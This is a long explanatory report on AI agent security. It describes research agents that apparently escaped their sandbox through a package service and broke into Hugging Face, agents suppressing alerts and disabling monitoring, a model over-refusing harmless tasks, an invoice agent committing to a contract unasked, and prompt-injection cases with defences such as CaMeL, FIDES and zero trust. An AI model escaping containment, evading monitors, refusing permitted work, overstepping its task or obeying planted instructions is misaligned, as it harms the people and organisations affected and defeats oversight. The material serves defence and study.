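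The two companies discovered the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

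Like Organization A in the Wi-Fi case, Hugging Face could not identify the source of the attack from its own records alone. OpenAI could more easily have noticed the attack as it happened, because traffic to outside companies was leaving through its package service. Such a service normally contacts a fairly short list of registries, so an alarm for traffic to other destinations might have caught the agents several days earlier.

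### The repairs

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its workers, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters, and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Its disclosure does not mention giving the workers narrower credentials, which would limit the damage the next time someone finds a flaw in them.

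On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and began denying all outgoing traffic from its research containers. It soon removed Artifactory from that environment and required each job to run in a small virtual machine, which separates the job from the host computer more strongly than a container does. It also started rebuilding the compromised cluster, along with its database and storage. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

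For the longer term, OpenAI is restricting outgoing traffic to a list of approved destinations. High-risk jobs cannot use any other service to reach the internet, except a tightly controlled cache of web content. This rule addresses the mistake in the original design, which blocked the containers' own connections but not the route through Artifactory. To enforce the rule, OpenAI has to trace every chain of permitted connections to its end, and do so again whenever someone adds a service.

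The high-risk jobs also get two separate layers of network control, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster. If agents get past the first, the second should still contain them. Further controls should prevent a job, or a service that agents have taken over, from changing its own network limits.

OpenAI is also expanding its use of software that checks the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident, so the software should be good at recognising what happened here. It may do less well with behaviour that nobody has seen before.

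An earlier alert would also have been useless if the staff had again let the test continue. When a serious alert is raised, OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. Both changes make stopping the default, so they address what went wrong in June more directly.

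The monitoring and the means of stopping a test have to be out of the agents' reach. OpenAI reported another problem in October, when it discovered that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### Familiar weaknesses and faster attackers

The incident can be read as an ordinary security failure. OpenAI gave many jobs the same credential and let them all reach a service with internet access. Hugging Face kept powerful credentials on machines that opened strangers' files. Each company had a warning and did not respond to it promptly. Security engineers knew about these kinds of mistakes long before AI agents existed. According to Tech Trenches, Hugging Face considered its weaknesses familiar and thought a capable human attacker could have found them. SC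 Media similarly places the important bugs in "ordinary isolation and data-processing code".

Others put more weight on the agents' abilities. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* argues that containers do not reliably contain such agents, which are already good at combining several flaws into one route. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, concludes that without extra safeguards, the best models will find a way in if one exists. He points out that JFrog credits OpenAI staff in its release notes with reporting eight flaws in Artifactory. OpenAI could not have installed fixes for flaws JFrog did not know about.

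The best evidence for this second view is that OpenAI's repair lasted only a day. A skilled human team might also have found a new route through Artifactory, but few defenders would expect it to do so that quickly.

Poor design explains more of the damage than the agents' abilities do. If Artifactory had offered only packages that OpenAI had already downloaded and checked, and had no internet connection, taking it over would not have given the agents internet access. If each worker had held a credential for a single dataset, the agents would have found it much harder to reach other clusters. The agents' abilities matter more for deciding how urgently to fix such problems. An organisation might once have left a weak service in place for years because no attacker had the time or patience to examine it, but agents can examine far more services.

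Suppose each attempt to get past a control has a 1 in 5,000 chance of success. A human team that made 200 attempts would have about a 4% chance of getting through. Agents that made 17,600 attempts, the number of actions Hugging Face recovered, would have about a 97% chance. A control that was adequate against people can therefore be almost useless against agents, even if the agents' attempts are no cleverer.

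OpenAI's conclusion draws on both views. It writes that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever", but that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once.

This is reasonable, but the agents in this incident got past controls one at a time, keeping what they gained from each. In the example, a second control of equal strength would lower their chance of success only from 97% to 94% if they could make another 17,600 attempts from their new position. The second control becomes much more valuable if someone notices the first breach and shuts the agents out before they get past the second control too. Extra layers therefore depend on a fast response, which neither company managed.

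OpenAI has some interest in presenting the incident as the start of a new era, since this makes its mistakes look less avoidable. But OpenAI acknowledges in its report that early signals could have led to a faster response, and most of its repairs are conventional.

### A lawsuit in California and questions from the EU

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Boone reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law and wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

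*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. The June alert and the short-lived repair in July support this argument. OpenAI can answer that the particular flaws were unknown, but it had already seen agents take over the same service before it restarted the tests.

A criminal case looks less likely. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier has asked why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the main US law against computer intrusion. He compares the incident to the Morris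 worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from the lab.

The European Commission is considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. The investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

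The EU's AI Act exempts research, and some legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during internal tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of that research properly. The case for exempting research is weaker when the research extends beyond the lab, as it did in these tests.

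## Keeping untrusted data from giving orders: trained caution, CaMeL and FIDES

Gemini itself had to determine whether to follow its user's instructions or those in a stranger's calendar invitation. Developers have tried two remedies. One is to train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. The other is to assume that attackers will sometimes succeed anyway, and to build software around the model that limits what a planted instruction can do. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025, take the second approach.

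### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy that ranks the developer's instructions first, the user's second and text from tools last. They trained a model on examples in which these sources conflicted, so that it would learn to follow the higher-ranking one. An agent using this model should ignore a line on the architects' printer telling it to email the client list.

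The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, gives tool outputs no authority by default. The model should treat any instruction in them as information. A user can give a document some authority, for example by asking the model to follow the steps in a repair manual.

Anthropic gives similar guidance in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It also asks Claude to match its trust in an information channel to the channel's security, which depends partly on who can write to it, and never to assume that a channel is completely secure. This is good advice for an agent that reads a suspect printer, but the agent may not know who can write to a channel. The log and calendar studies showed that even the owner of a record may overlook the outsiders who contribute to it.

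### How often planted instructions still work

Newer models resist planted instructions much better than older ones, but the results depend heavily on the setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures that OpenAI published in August 2026. An automated attacker posing as a user tried to override the developer's instructions and succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material the agent read through its tools succeeded 3.77% of the time. Both figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so they do not measure the chance of a real break-in.

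Agents that use a browser or a whole computer are easier to attack. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 from May 2026. Without additional safeguards, 31.5% of hijacking attempts succeeded. The safeguards cut the rate to 0.5%. Anthropic reports that its later Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

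Repeated attempts also help the attacker. In February, VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, and safeguards lowered this only to 57.1%. In the same report, an attack on the model in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts.

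Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacks on each of five models working in teams of agents. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against the older GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as immunity, because their benchmark used a fixed set of attacks. Large-scale tests in which attackers adapt their methods to the target have found successful attacks against every leading model tested.

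Caution has a price as well. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in this benchmark, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues class the instruction hierarchy as a defence that makes attacks less likely but cannot rule them out. They designed FIDES to provide firmer guarantees for uses such as banking and medicine.

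### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide an agent's work between two language models. One plans the work and never reads untrusted text, while the other reads that text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3 pm.

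1. The planning model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, starts running the program. It fetches the chat messages and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to the quarantined model, which has no tools. This model has to return an email address.
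4. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the address. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it, and a policy for each tool uses these records to allow or refuse the action.

An attacker who plants an instruction in the channel can mislead only the quarantined model, which can't send or delete anything. The attacker also can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finished writing it before the quarantined model read the channel.

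The attacker can still change the data, though. If the quarantined model returns the attacker's address as Bob's, the program runs as planned but sends the message to the wrong person. The check in step 4 is meant to catch this. The address came from a channel where other people can post, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the message.

Hardy wanted to keep the Tymshare compiler's two sources of authority separate. CaMeL does something similar for an agent, using ordinary software outside the model, where David C thought designers should put safeguards.

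### How FIDES combines provenance labels

FIDES also has a planning model and a quarantined one, but its planner chooses one step at a time and can look at trusted results along the way. Costa and colleagues give each piece of data a provenance label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. T ⊑ U means that T is at least as trusted as U. The symbol ⊔ combines two labels and keeps the less trusted one, so T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U.

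If a tool or model produces a result from *n* inputs with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the label of the result is

ℓ(result) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

A summary of nine trusted reports and one stranger's email is therefore untrusted. The planner's decisions are labeled the same way. Once the planner has read the stranger's email, its next choice of tool is also untrusted, because nobody can tell how much the email influenced that choice.

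Before a tool runs, conventional software compares these labels with the levels that the tool requires. Let *c* be the planner's choice to use the tool, *a*ᵢ the tool's inputs, and *r* the least trusted label that the policy accepts for each. The tool runs only if

ℓ(*c*) ⊑ *r*(*c*) and ℓ(*a*ᵢ) ⊑ *r*(*a*ᵢ) for every input *i*

The strictest policy sets every *r* to T. A looser policy for sending messages might require a trusted choice and a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message, so that the agent can pass on the results of a web search.

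A second set of labels protects secrets by recording who may read each piece of data. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. The agent may send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) shows how this helps when an attacker has already fooled the planner. In its example, an agent is sorting public bug reports when it reads a planted instruction to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. The agent opens the file, but the software marks the contents as private and blocks the comment.

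Under these rules, a single untrusted email could stop an agent from doing anything important for the rest of the task. FIDES reduces this problem by storing untrusted data in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name, which the planner can pass to a tool or to the quarantined model. The planner can also ask the quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. FIDES adds the type of answer to the label, because a yes or no has far less room for a planted instruction than a paragraph.

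### A repair ticket for a suspect printer

Suppose the architects suspect that someone has tampered with their printer, which also seems to need repair. The office manager asks an agent to check the printer's status page and, if it shows a fault, to send a ticket to the maintenance company. The firm has given everything from the printer the label U.

FIDES fetches the page and stores it in a variable. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the page reports a fault and accepts only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, it asks for the type of fault, chosen from a list of five, and for a short description. The firm's policy for the ticket could look like this:

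| Part of the ticket | Label required | Source | May the status page fill it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that receives the ticket | T | Supplier list | No |
| Printer to repair | T | Equipment list | No |
| Phone number for questions | T | Staff directory | No |
| Spending limit | T | Manager's request | No |
| Type of fault | U, from a list of five | Status page | Yes |
| Description of the fault | U, free text | Status page | Yes, marked as text from the printer |

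An attacker might put a phone number on the status page, hoping that the technician will call it and give away information. The number has the label U, but the field requires T. Since U ⊑ T is false, the software blocks the ticket if the agent tries to use the number. An instruction to send out the client list also fails, because the quarantined model has neither the list nor a way to send it. At worst, the instruction ends up in the description of the fault.

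The yes-or-no answer needs an exception to the strict rule because it is untrusted data from the printer, and the planner has to read it before deciding whether to send a ticket. Costa and colleagues allow a policy to accept such an answer because it is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. But the attacker still controls the answer, so a compromised printer could report no fault, and the agent would then not call the technician who might have discovered the compromise.

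### Completed tasks, blocked attacks and cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, along with planted attacks. Using GPT-4o, they compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, with and without the policy checks. The table shows the share of tasks each completed when there was no attack, and how many attacks succeeded in a separate test. It leaves out cases that the benchmark scored as successful attacks but the researchers rejected on inspection.

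| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES without checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

The checks stopped every attack on both designs. With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary agent because it hid untrusted data, but still far fewer than the ordinary agent completed with the checks off. Many of its failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or calling tools it did not need. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES without checks came within 6.3% of the ordinary agent.

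Better models also lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave teams of agents 112 multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In their attack benchmark, it reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

These tests left out the policy checks in CaMeL's step 4, so they probably understate how much its full protection reduces the number of tasks it completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning the checks on halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completes.

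The attack benchmark can't measure how much the strongest models gain from CaMeL, because its attacks almost never worked on them even without CaMeL. An operator who accepts a 13-point drop in completed work is mainly getting protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. That may be worthwhile for an agent that makes payments, but less so for one that only drafts replies for a person to read.

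Both designs also take longer. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of calls, so a task that involves checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds. *ToolFence* (2026) adds that CaMeL may have to rewrite its program after an error. Costa and colleagues acknowledge they did not design FIDES for speed and suggest asking the quarantined model several questions at once.

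CaMeLoT saves some of this effort by checking CaMeL's program before it runs. Suppose a company's policy requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL might analyse an alert at length and detect only at the last step that its program never requested approval. CaMeLoT detects the omission at the start and has the planning model correct it.

### Tasks in which the data has to shape the plan

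Some tasks are hard to plan without reading the data first. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks this way, but more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. With the checks on, FIDES blocks most of these tasks, as its designers intended.

The architects' invoice agent has a job of this kind. If every input to a payment must be trusted, the agent can't pay any invoice, because the amount comes from a scanned document. The firm could let the scan supply the amount, up to a limit, and take the account number from its own supplier records. Using those records would also stop the invoice with the wrong account number, but a person would have to enter each new supplier's details.

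CaMeL's program can include alternatives, such as one action for a paper jam and another for empty toner, and run one of them depending on the data. Similarly, FIDES can let the quarantined model choose from a list of tasks. Both require someone to foresee the options, so they do not work for a request such as "follow the instructions on the website to renew our licence", where the user wants an outside text to determine the steps.

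*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which outside sources often contain instructions the agent needs. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of five models, even when there was no attack. GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%.

Most of these models were fairly old. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL worked reasonably well only after they had described the exact format of each tool's output, because the planning model has to write code for results it never sees. Even so, a score of zero suggests that CaMeL is a poor choice for open-ended work on the web. It is better suited to routine jobs with known steps, such as the repair ticket.

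### Wrong, missing and lost labels

The rules protect an agent only if someone has labelled the data correctly. In the FIDES experiment, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This was a reasonable way to test the rules, but it meant no attack could come from a field they had wrongly trusted. A company has to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use.

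Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its toolkit for building agents. This version treats data from a tool as trusted if the developer has not labelled it. Microsoft has asked users whether to reverse this default. Reversing it would be safer, since developers tend to forget to label sources they never thought of as risky, but it would also block more legitimate work until they had labelled everything.

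Labels can also disappear when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague over Slack. One agent read the applicants' records, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent had the records summarised and included the summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messaging. The third agent treated the whole request as an order from its user. Its planning model therefore read the planted instruction as part of that order, and the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

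The team calls this "boundary laundering". Its solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the data's labels attached. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against it, and the two strongest models' task completion rates were less than one percentage point lower than with CaMeL alone. The architects' repair ticket carries the same risk if the maintenance company uses an agent to read its tickets. The fault description would need to arrive with its U label, and the company's software would have to enforce it.

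Even within one agent, the software may fail to label data that reveals a secret. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program starts with a public note that a customer is rich, and changes the note only if the customer's secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never touches the note, so CaMeL doesn't mark it as secret, and anyone who reads it can tell that the balance is high. FIDES accepts some leaks of this kind because preventing them all would block too many useful actions.

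Garby and colleagues closed this gap in their own system and checked the proof by computer. An agent they built with the system resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and completed about as many of the tasks as CaMeL does without its policy checks. The proof covers how the system handles labels, but people must still assign the right ones.

### False facts in permitted fields

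A false fact gets through wherever the policy accepts untrusted data. If the printer falsely reports empty toner, the agent will send a correctly labelled ticket for a fault that doesn't exist. Costa and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an email gets the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The planner works correctly, but the user doesn't learn what the emails contained.

This does little harm in a repair ticket, where the worst likely result is an unnecessary visit. It matters much more in the cold store. Whether the fish has thawed is a yes-or-no question, so FIDES could treat the answer as nearly harmless. Restricting the type of answer limits what an attacker can say but doesn't limit the consequences, and a false yes could destroy the whole stock.

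The company should therefore set the required label according to the damage a wrong value could do. It would require a trusted input for destroying the fish but could accept an untrusted one for pausing deliveries.

### ATrust: deciding what to trust during the task

Zhang and Lu argue that fixed rules about trust make agents discard information they need. Their system, ATrust, initially treats only the user's request as trusted. Each time a tool returns something, a small language model divides it into passages and marks each one as related or unrelated to the task, given the information already trusted. ATrust condenses the related passages, adds them to the trusted information, and leaves out the rest, whether attacks or advertisements.

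In one test, the user had $1,810 in an account and asked the agent to leave enough for the electricity bill and transfer the rest to Alice. The electricity company's web page contained the form for looking up the bill and a planted instruction. A filter called PIGuard removed the whole page, so the agent guessed that the bill was $100 and transferred too much. ATrust removed only the planted instruction, so the agent found that the bill was $156.90 and transferred the correct amount.

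On AgentDyn, where CaMeL had completed no tasks, ATrust raised GPT-4o's completion rate from 53% to 63% when there was no attack. It also reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 4.4%. Across the tests with GPT-4o, it used only 9–16% more tokens than an undefended agent.

But ATrust again relies on a model to recognise what belongs in the task, and attackers can target that model. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time. When Zhang and Lu added a sentence to each attack claiming that the information was trustworthy and useful, the rate rose to 12.1%. Using a larger model to recognise what belongs would not necessarily help. Replacing the small model they had trained for this job with a general model more than 100 times its size raised the success rate of the original attacks to 35%.

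A passage can also be relevant to a task and still be false. The account number on an invoice is highly relevant to paying it, so ATrust could well accept a false one. Zhang and Lu assume that the agent's tools and the companies behind them are trustworthy, and that the attacker can only plant text in the data they hold. That assumption fails if an attacker controls a printer or accounting program.

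ATrust would be safer if it selected what the planner reads without changing the label. The agent could then use an outside web page to plan its next step, but FIDES would still treat the page, and any decision based on it, as untrusted. Payments and other actions that are hard to undo would still need a person's approval. Tallam and Miller suggest a similar arrangement for CaMeL, with few checks on reading, a quick confirmation for changes to the user's own files, and strict approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. The user would get more approval requests than with ATrust alone, but the agent could do most of its reading without interruption.

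## Zero trust and segmentation applied to agents: what official guidance asks for

CaMeL and FIDES control how an agent uses the data it reads. The organisation running the agent also has to decide which systems it may reach and what those systems should check before carrying out its requests. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies, recommends zero trust and segmentation for this. It also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which rules out much of what companies want agents for.

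### Agents as ordinary IT systems

The agencies argue that agents belong within an organisation's existing security arrangements. An agent is software that communicates over networks and uses other services, so it faces many of the same threats as any other program. The staff who already deal with stolen passwords can also deal with stolen agent tokens without a separate set of rules.

Much of the detailed advice would look familiar to a network administrator. Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and the company should keep a register of its agents and refuse requests from any not on it. A central policy decision point should check every request. High-risk agents should run in separate parts of the network, and no agent should be able to edit the logs. A person should approve actions that are high-impact or hard to undo. The system's designers or operators should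 decide which actions those are, because an agent that decided this could exempt itself.

Agents should also use only approved tools, in versions that the company regularly checks. The agencies warn that agents tend to pick tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to legitimate ones. An approved list helps with both problems, but it doesn't protect against an approved tool that an attacker later compromises.

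The agencies acknowledge that rules designed for people do not always work for agents, and that standards and security products for agents are immature. Until this improves, they want organisations to start with small tasks, extend access gradually and put reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also suggest that before a company gives an agent a tedious, low-value process, it should consider dropping the process altogether.

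Such caution can backfire. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, warns in *Zero risk isn't the job* that when security teams refuse requests for agents, employees connect them anyway and nobody monitors the result. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns about controls that make legitimate work difficult. Both companies would lose business if their customers kept agents to low-risk tasks, but they are probably right about the employees. A company that wants to follow the agencies' advice therefore needs a way to enforce it, such as having its finance system reject any agent not on the register.

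### Two ways to misuse the procurement agent

In the agencies' example, an attacker misuses a company's procurement agent through a compromised minor tool. The agent already breaks the agencies' rule about low-risk tasks. The company reviewed the agent's permissions only once, at installation, and other agents have since come to rely on its output.

The scenario leaves open how the attacker gets from the tool to the agent's permissions. Suppose the tool looks up delivery dates. If it holds a copy of the agent's access token, the attacker can steal the token and use it from another computer. Zero trust handles this fairly well because the finance system can require proof that the request comes from the agent's own machine.

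The attacker could instead plant text in the tool's replies and let the agent make the requests. The agent then has valid credentials, runs on the right machine and has permission to approve payments. This hijacked agent is a much harder test for the seven tenets of zero trust that Rose and colleagues set out in 2020. They warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task for them, but they wrote the tenets mainly to keep out requesters who should not have access.

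### The seven tenets and the procurement agent

Under the first tenet, every data source and computing service is a resource. The company's finance system, mailboxes and contract store already count. The company has to add the agent's tools and stored memory, and keep the list current, because a tool that can only read data today may be able to change it after an update. But the list does not show who could influence the agent through each resource. Zero trust protects resources from whoever requests access to them, whereas in this attack the resource harms the requester.

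The rule that all communication must be secure, even inside the company's network, applies to agents almost unchanged. The agencies want agents and services to prove their identities to each other whenever they connect. This prevents an outsider from posing as the delivery tool or altering its replies on the way. It does not help when the attacker controls the tool, because its malicious replies still arrive encrypted, intact and from the right sender.

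Zero trust also grants access one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs. An employee might log in to the finance system, pay three bills and log out, but an agent's session can last for hours, and each new piece of text may change what it does next. Rose and colleagues allow access based on a check made "sometime recently", which is too loose for an agent. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permissions that the company checked only at start-up. An attacker who compromises its scheduling tool can use those permissions to reach customers' accounts, then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request afresh would give the company a chance to stop the attack.

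Least privilege is harder to apply. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company can set the minimum permissions for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable. One answer is to set permissions for each task. When a manager asks the procurement agent to compare three quotes, the agent gets permission to read only those quotes, so a hijacker cannot use that task to pay anyone. But when the manager asks it to pay a supplier, the agent needs permission to make a payment, which a hijacker could misuse.

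Access should depend on the requester's identity, the state of its device and its usual behaviour. For the procurement agent, it also needs to depend on who assigned the task, which purchase order the payment belongs to and where the bank details came from. The access policy could then allow a payment to an account in the company's supplier records and block one to an account that first appeared in the delivery tool's reply. FIDES's labels provide this kind of information, and Booth and colleagues want to explore tracking the sources of an agent's data for the same purpose.

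Even a detailed policy may not account for why an agent takes an action. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a new contract. An employee would probably have asked a manager, and a conventional program would have stopped because it had no rule for renewals. An attacker could exploit the same gap by making a harmful payment look necessary for the task.

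Unusual behaviour is also a weaker sign of compromise in an agent than in conventional software. If a backup program does the same thing every night, any change is suspicious. The agencies note that an agent may act differently when given the same prompt twice, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch a hijacker may also go off during normal work.

Another tenet is to monitor the health of every device and program. The agencies extend it by asking agents to prove through attestation that they are running the expected code. This check should also cover the agent's model, standing instructions and tool settings. It would detect replaced agent software, and might reveal the altered delivery tool if the company could inspect that tool. The hijacked agent would still pass because its software has not changed. The attacker's text is in its prompt, which constantly receives new text from tools.

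Zero trust requires these checks before access and repeats them during a session, sometimes by asking the user to log in again. A new login can expose a thief who has taken over an employee's open session but lacks the employee's phone. An agent has no phone, and Rose and colleagues noted that software agents might face a lower standard, such as needing only a secret key where a person would also need a second factor. The agencies raise this standard by requiring a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged request. This stops someone with an old stolen token, but a hijacked agent still has its own key and can produce a new proof each time. A person's approval is the nearest substitute for the second factor, provided the person sees the account number and its source as well as the agent's summary.

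The last tenet is to collect as much information as possible and use it to improve security. In the procurement case, a log that recorded only the agent's name and the payment would look normal, so the company also needs to record who started the task, what each tool returned and who approved the result. Such logs can be large and repetitive, and the agencies admit that useful signals are hard to find in them.

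The agent must not be able to alter this evidence. The agencies describe a malicious insider who asks an update agent with broad write access to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

They also suggest checking whether an agent does what it says it intends to do. This could catch an agent that conceals its actions, but it might miss a hijacked one that reports them openly. A procurement agent, for example, might say that it is updating a supplier's bank details, because the text from the delivery tool presented this as part of the job.

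### Limits that hold after a hijacking

Since the hijacked agent passes the identity checks, the company also needs limits that work regardless of who controls it. OpenAI recommends working out the most serious result an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision, and placing each limit as close as possible to the system it protects.

Suppose the procurement agent may approve payments of up to $5,000 each. A hijacker who gets it to make 60 payments overnight can take $300,000. If the finance system also limits the agent to $20,000 a day, the loss falls to $20,000. Restricting payments to accounts in the supplier records would make even that hard to steal, as long as the hijacker can't use the agent to add a new account to those records or edit them in any other way.

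The agencies also recommend dividing duties among agents, so that one reads outside material and another carries out actions. They suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person to approve as well when the stakes are high. Several agents add little protection if they run on the same model and read the same poisoned reply, because that reply can mislead all of them in the same way. An agent that checked the payment against the original purchase order, without reading the delivery tool's text, would be more useful.

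### Agents as links between segments

Segmentation limits which machines can connect to each other, and an agent with access to several segments can remove much of that protection. Suppose a company has 200 machines in ten segments of 20. An intruder who takes over one machine can eventually reach the others in its segment but cannot cross into another, and so gets at most 20 machines.

Now the company gives an agent permission to read from and write to the machines in four segments of 20 machines each. An intruder in one of the four plants text where the agent will read it, and the hijacked agent changes files or settings in the other three. The intruder's reach rises to 80 machines without any forbidden connection. If the intruder starts in a fifth segment of 20 machines, which the agent can read but not change, the intruder's reach is 100 machines.

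Several agents can together link the whole network. Suppose agent A works in segments 1 to 4, B in segments 4 to 7, and C in segments 7 to 10. An intruder in segment 1 could hijack A and have it leave text in segment 4 for B to read. B could then do the same for C in segment 7, giving the intruder a path to all 200 machines. No agent has access to more than four segments, so a company that reviewed them one at a time would miss this path.

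These figures are upper limits, because the intruder still has to hijack the agent. If a planted text works 5% of the time, one attempt in the first example gives an average reach of 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 23 machines. With 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 92%, and the average reach rises to about 75. A model that resists most attacks therefore gives much less protection than a segment boundary if nobody notices the failed attempts. The hijacker may also be unable to take over any machine in that segment if the agent can only enter a date and a quantity in a form.

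Reading and writing create different risks. If an agent can read from four 20-machine segments but write to only one, an intruder can tamper with at most 40 machines, the 20 where the intruder started and the 20 the agent can change. But the agent could still collect secrets from all 80 machines in the segments it reads and leave them somewhere the intruder can read them. OpenAI advises companies to test permissions together, because access to sensitive data becomes much more dangerous when an agent can also send messages.

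### What separate agents would cost

The company could replace the single agent with four, each working in one segment. An attacker who hijacks one agent is then limited to 20 machines again, but only if the agents are separate in practice. They need their own credentials, and they must not share a memory or any service through which one can pass text to another. Agents in OpenAI's isolated test runs found each other through a shared package service. The company's four agents also can't take orders from a coordinating agent that reads free text from all of them, because someone who hijacked the coordinator could reach all 80 machines, much as a calendar invitation reached the windows through Gemini's main model.

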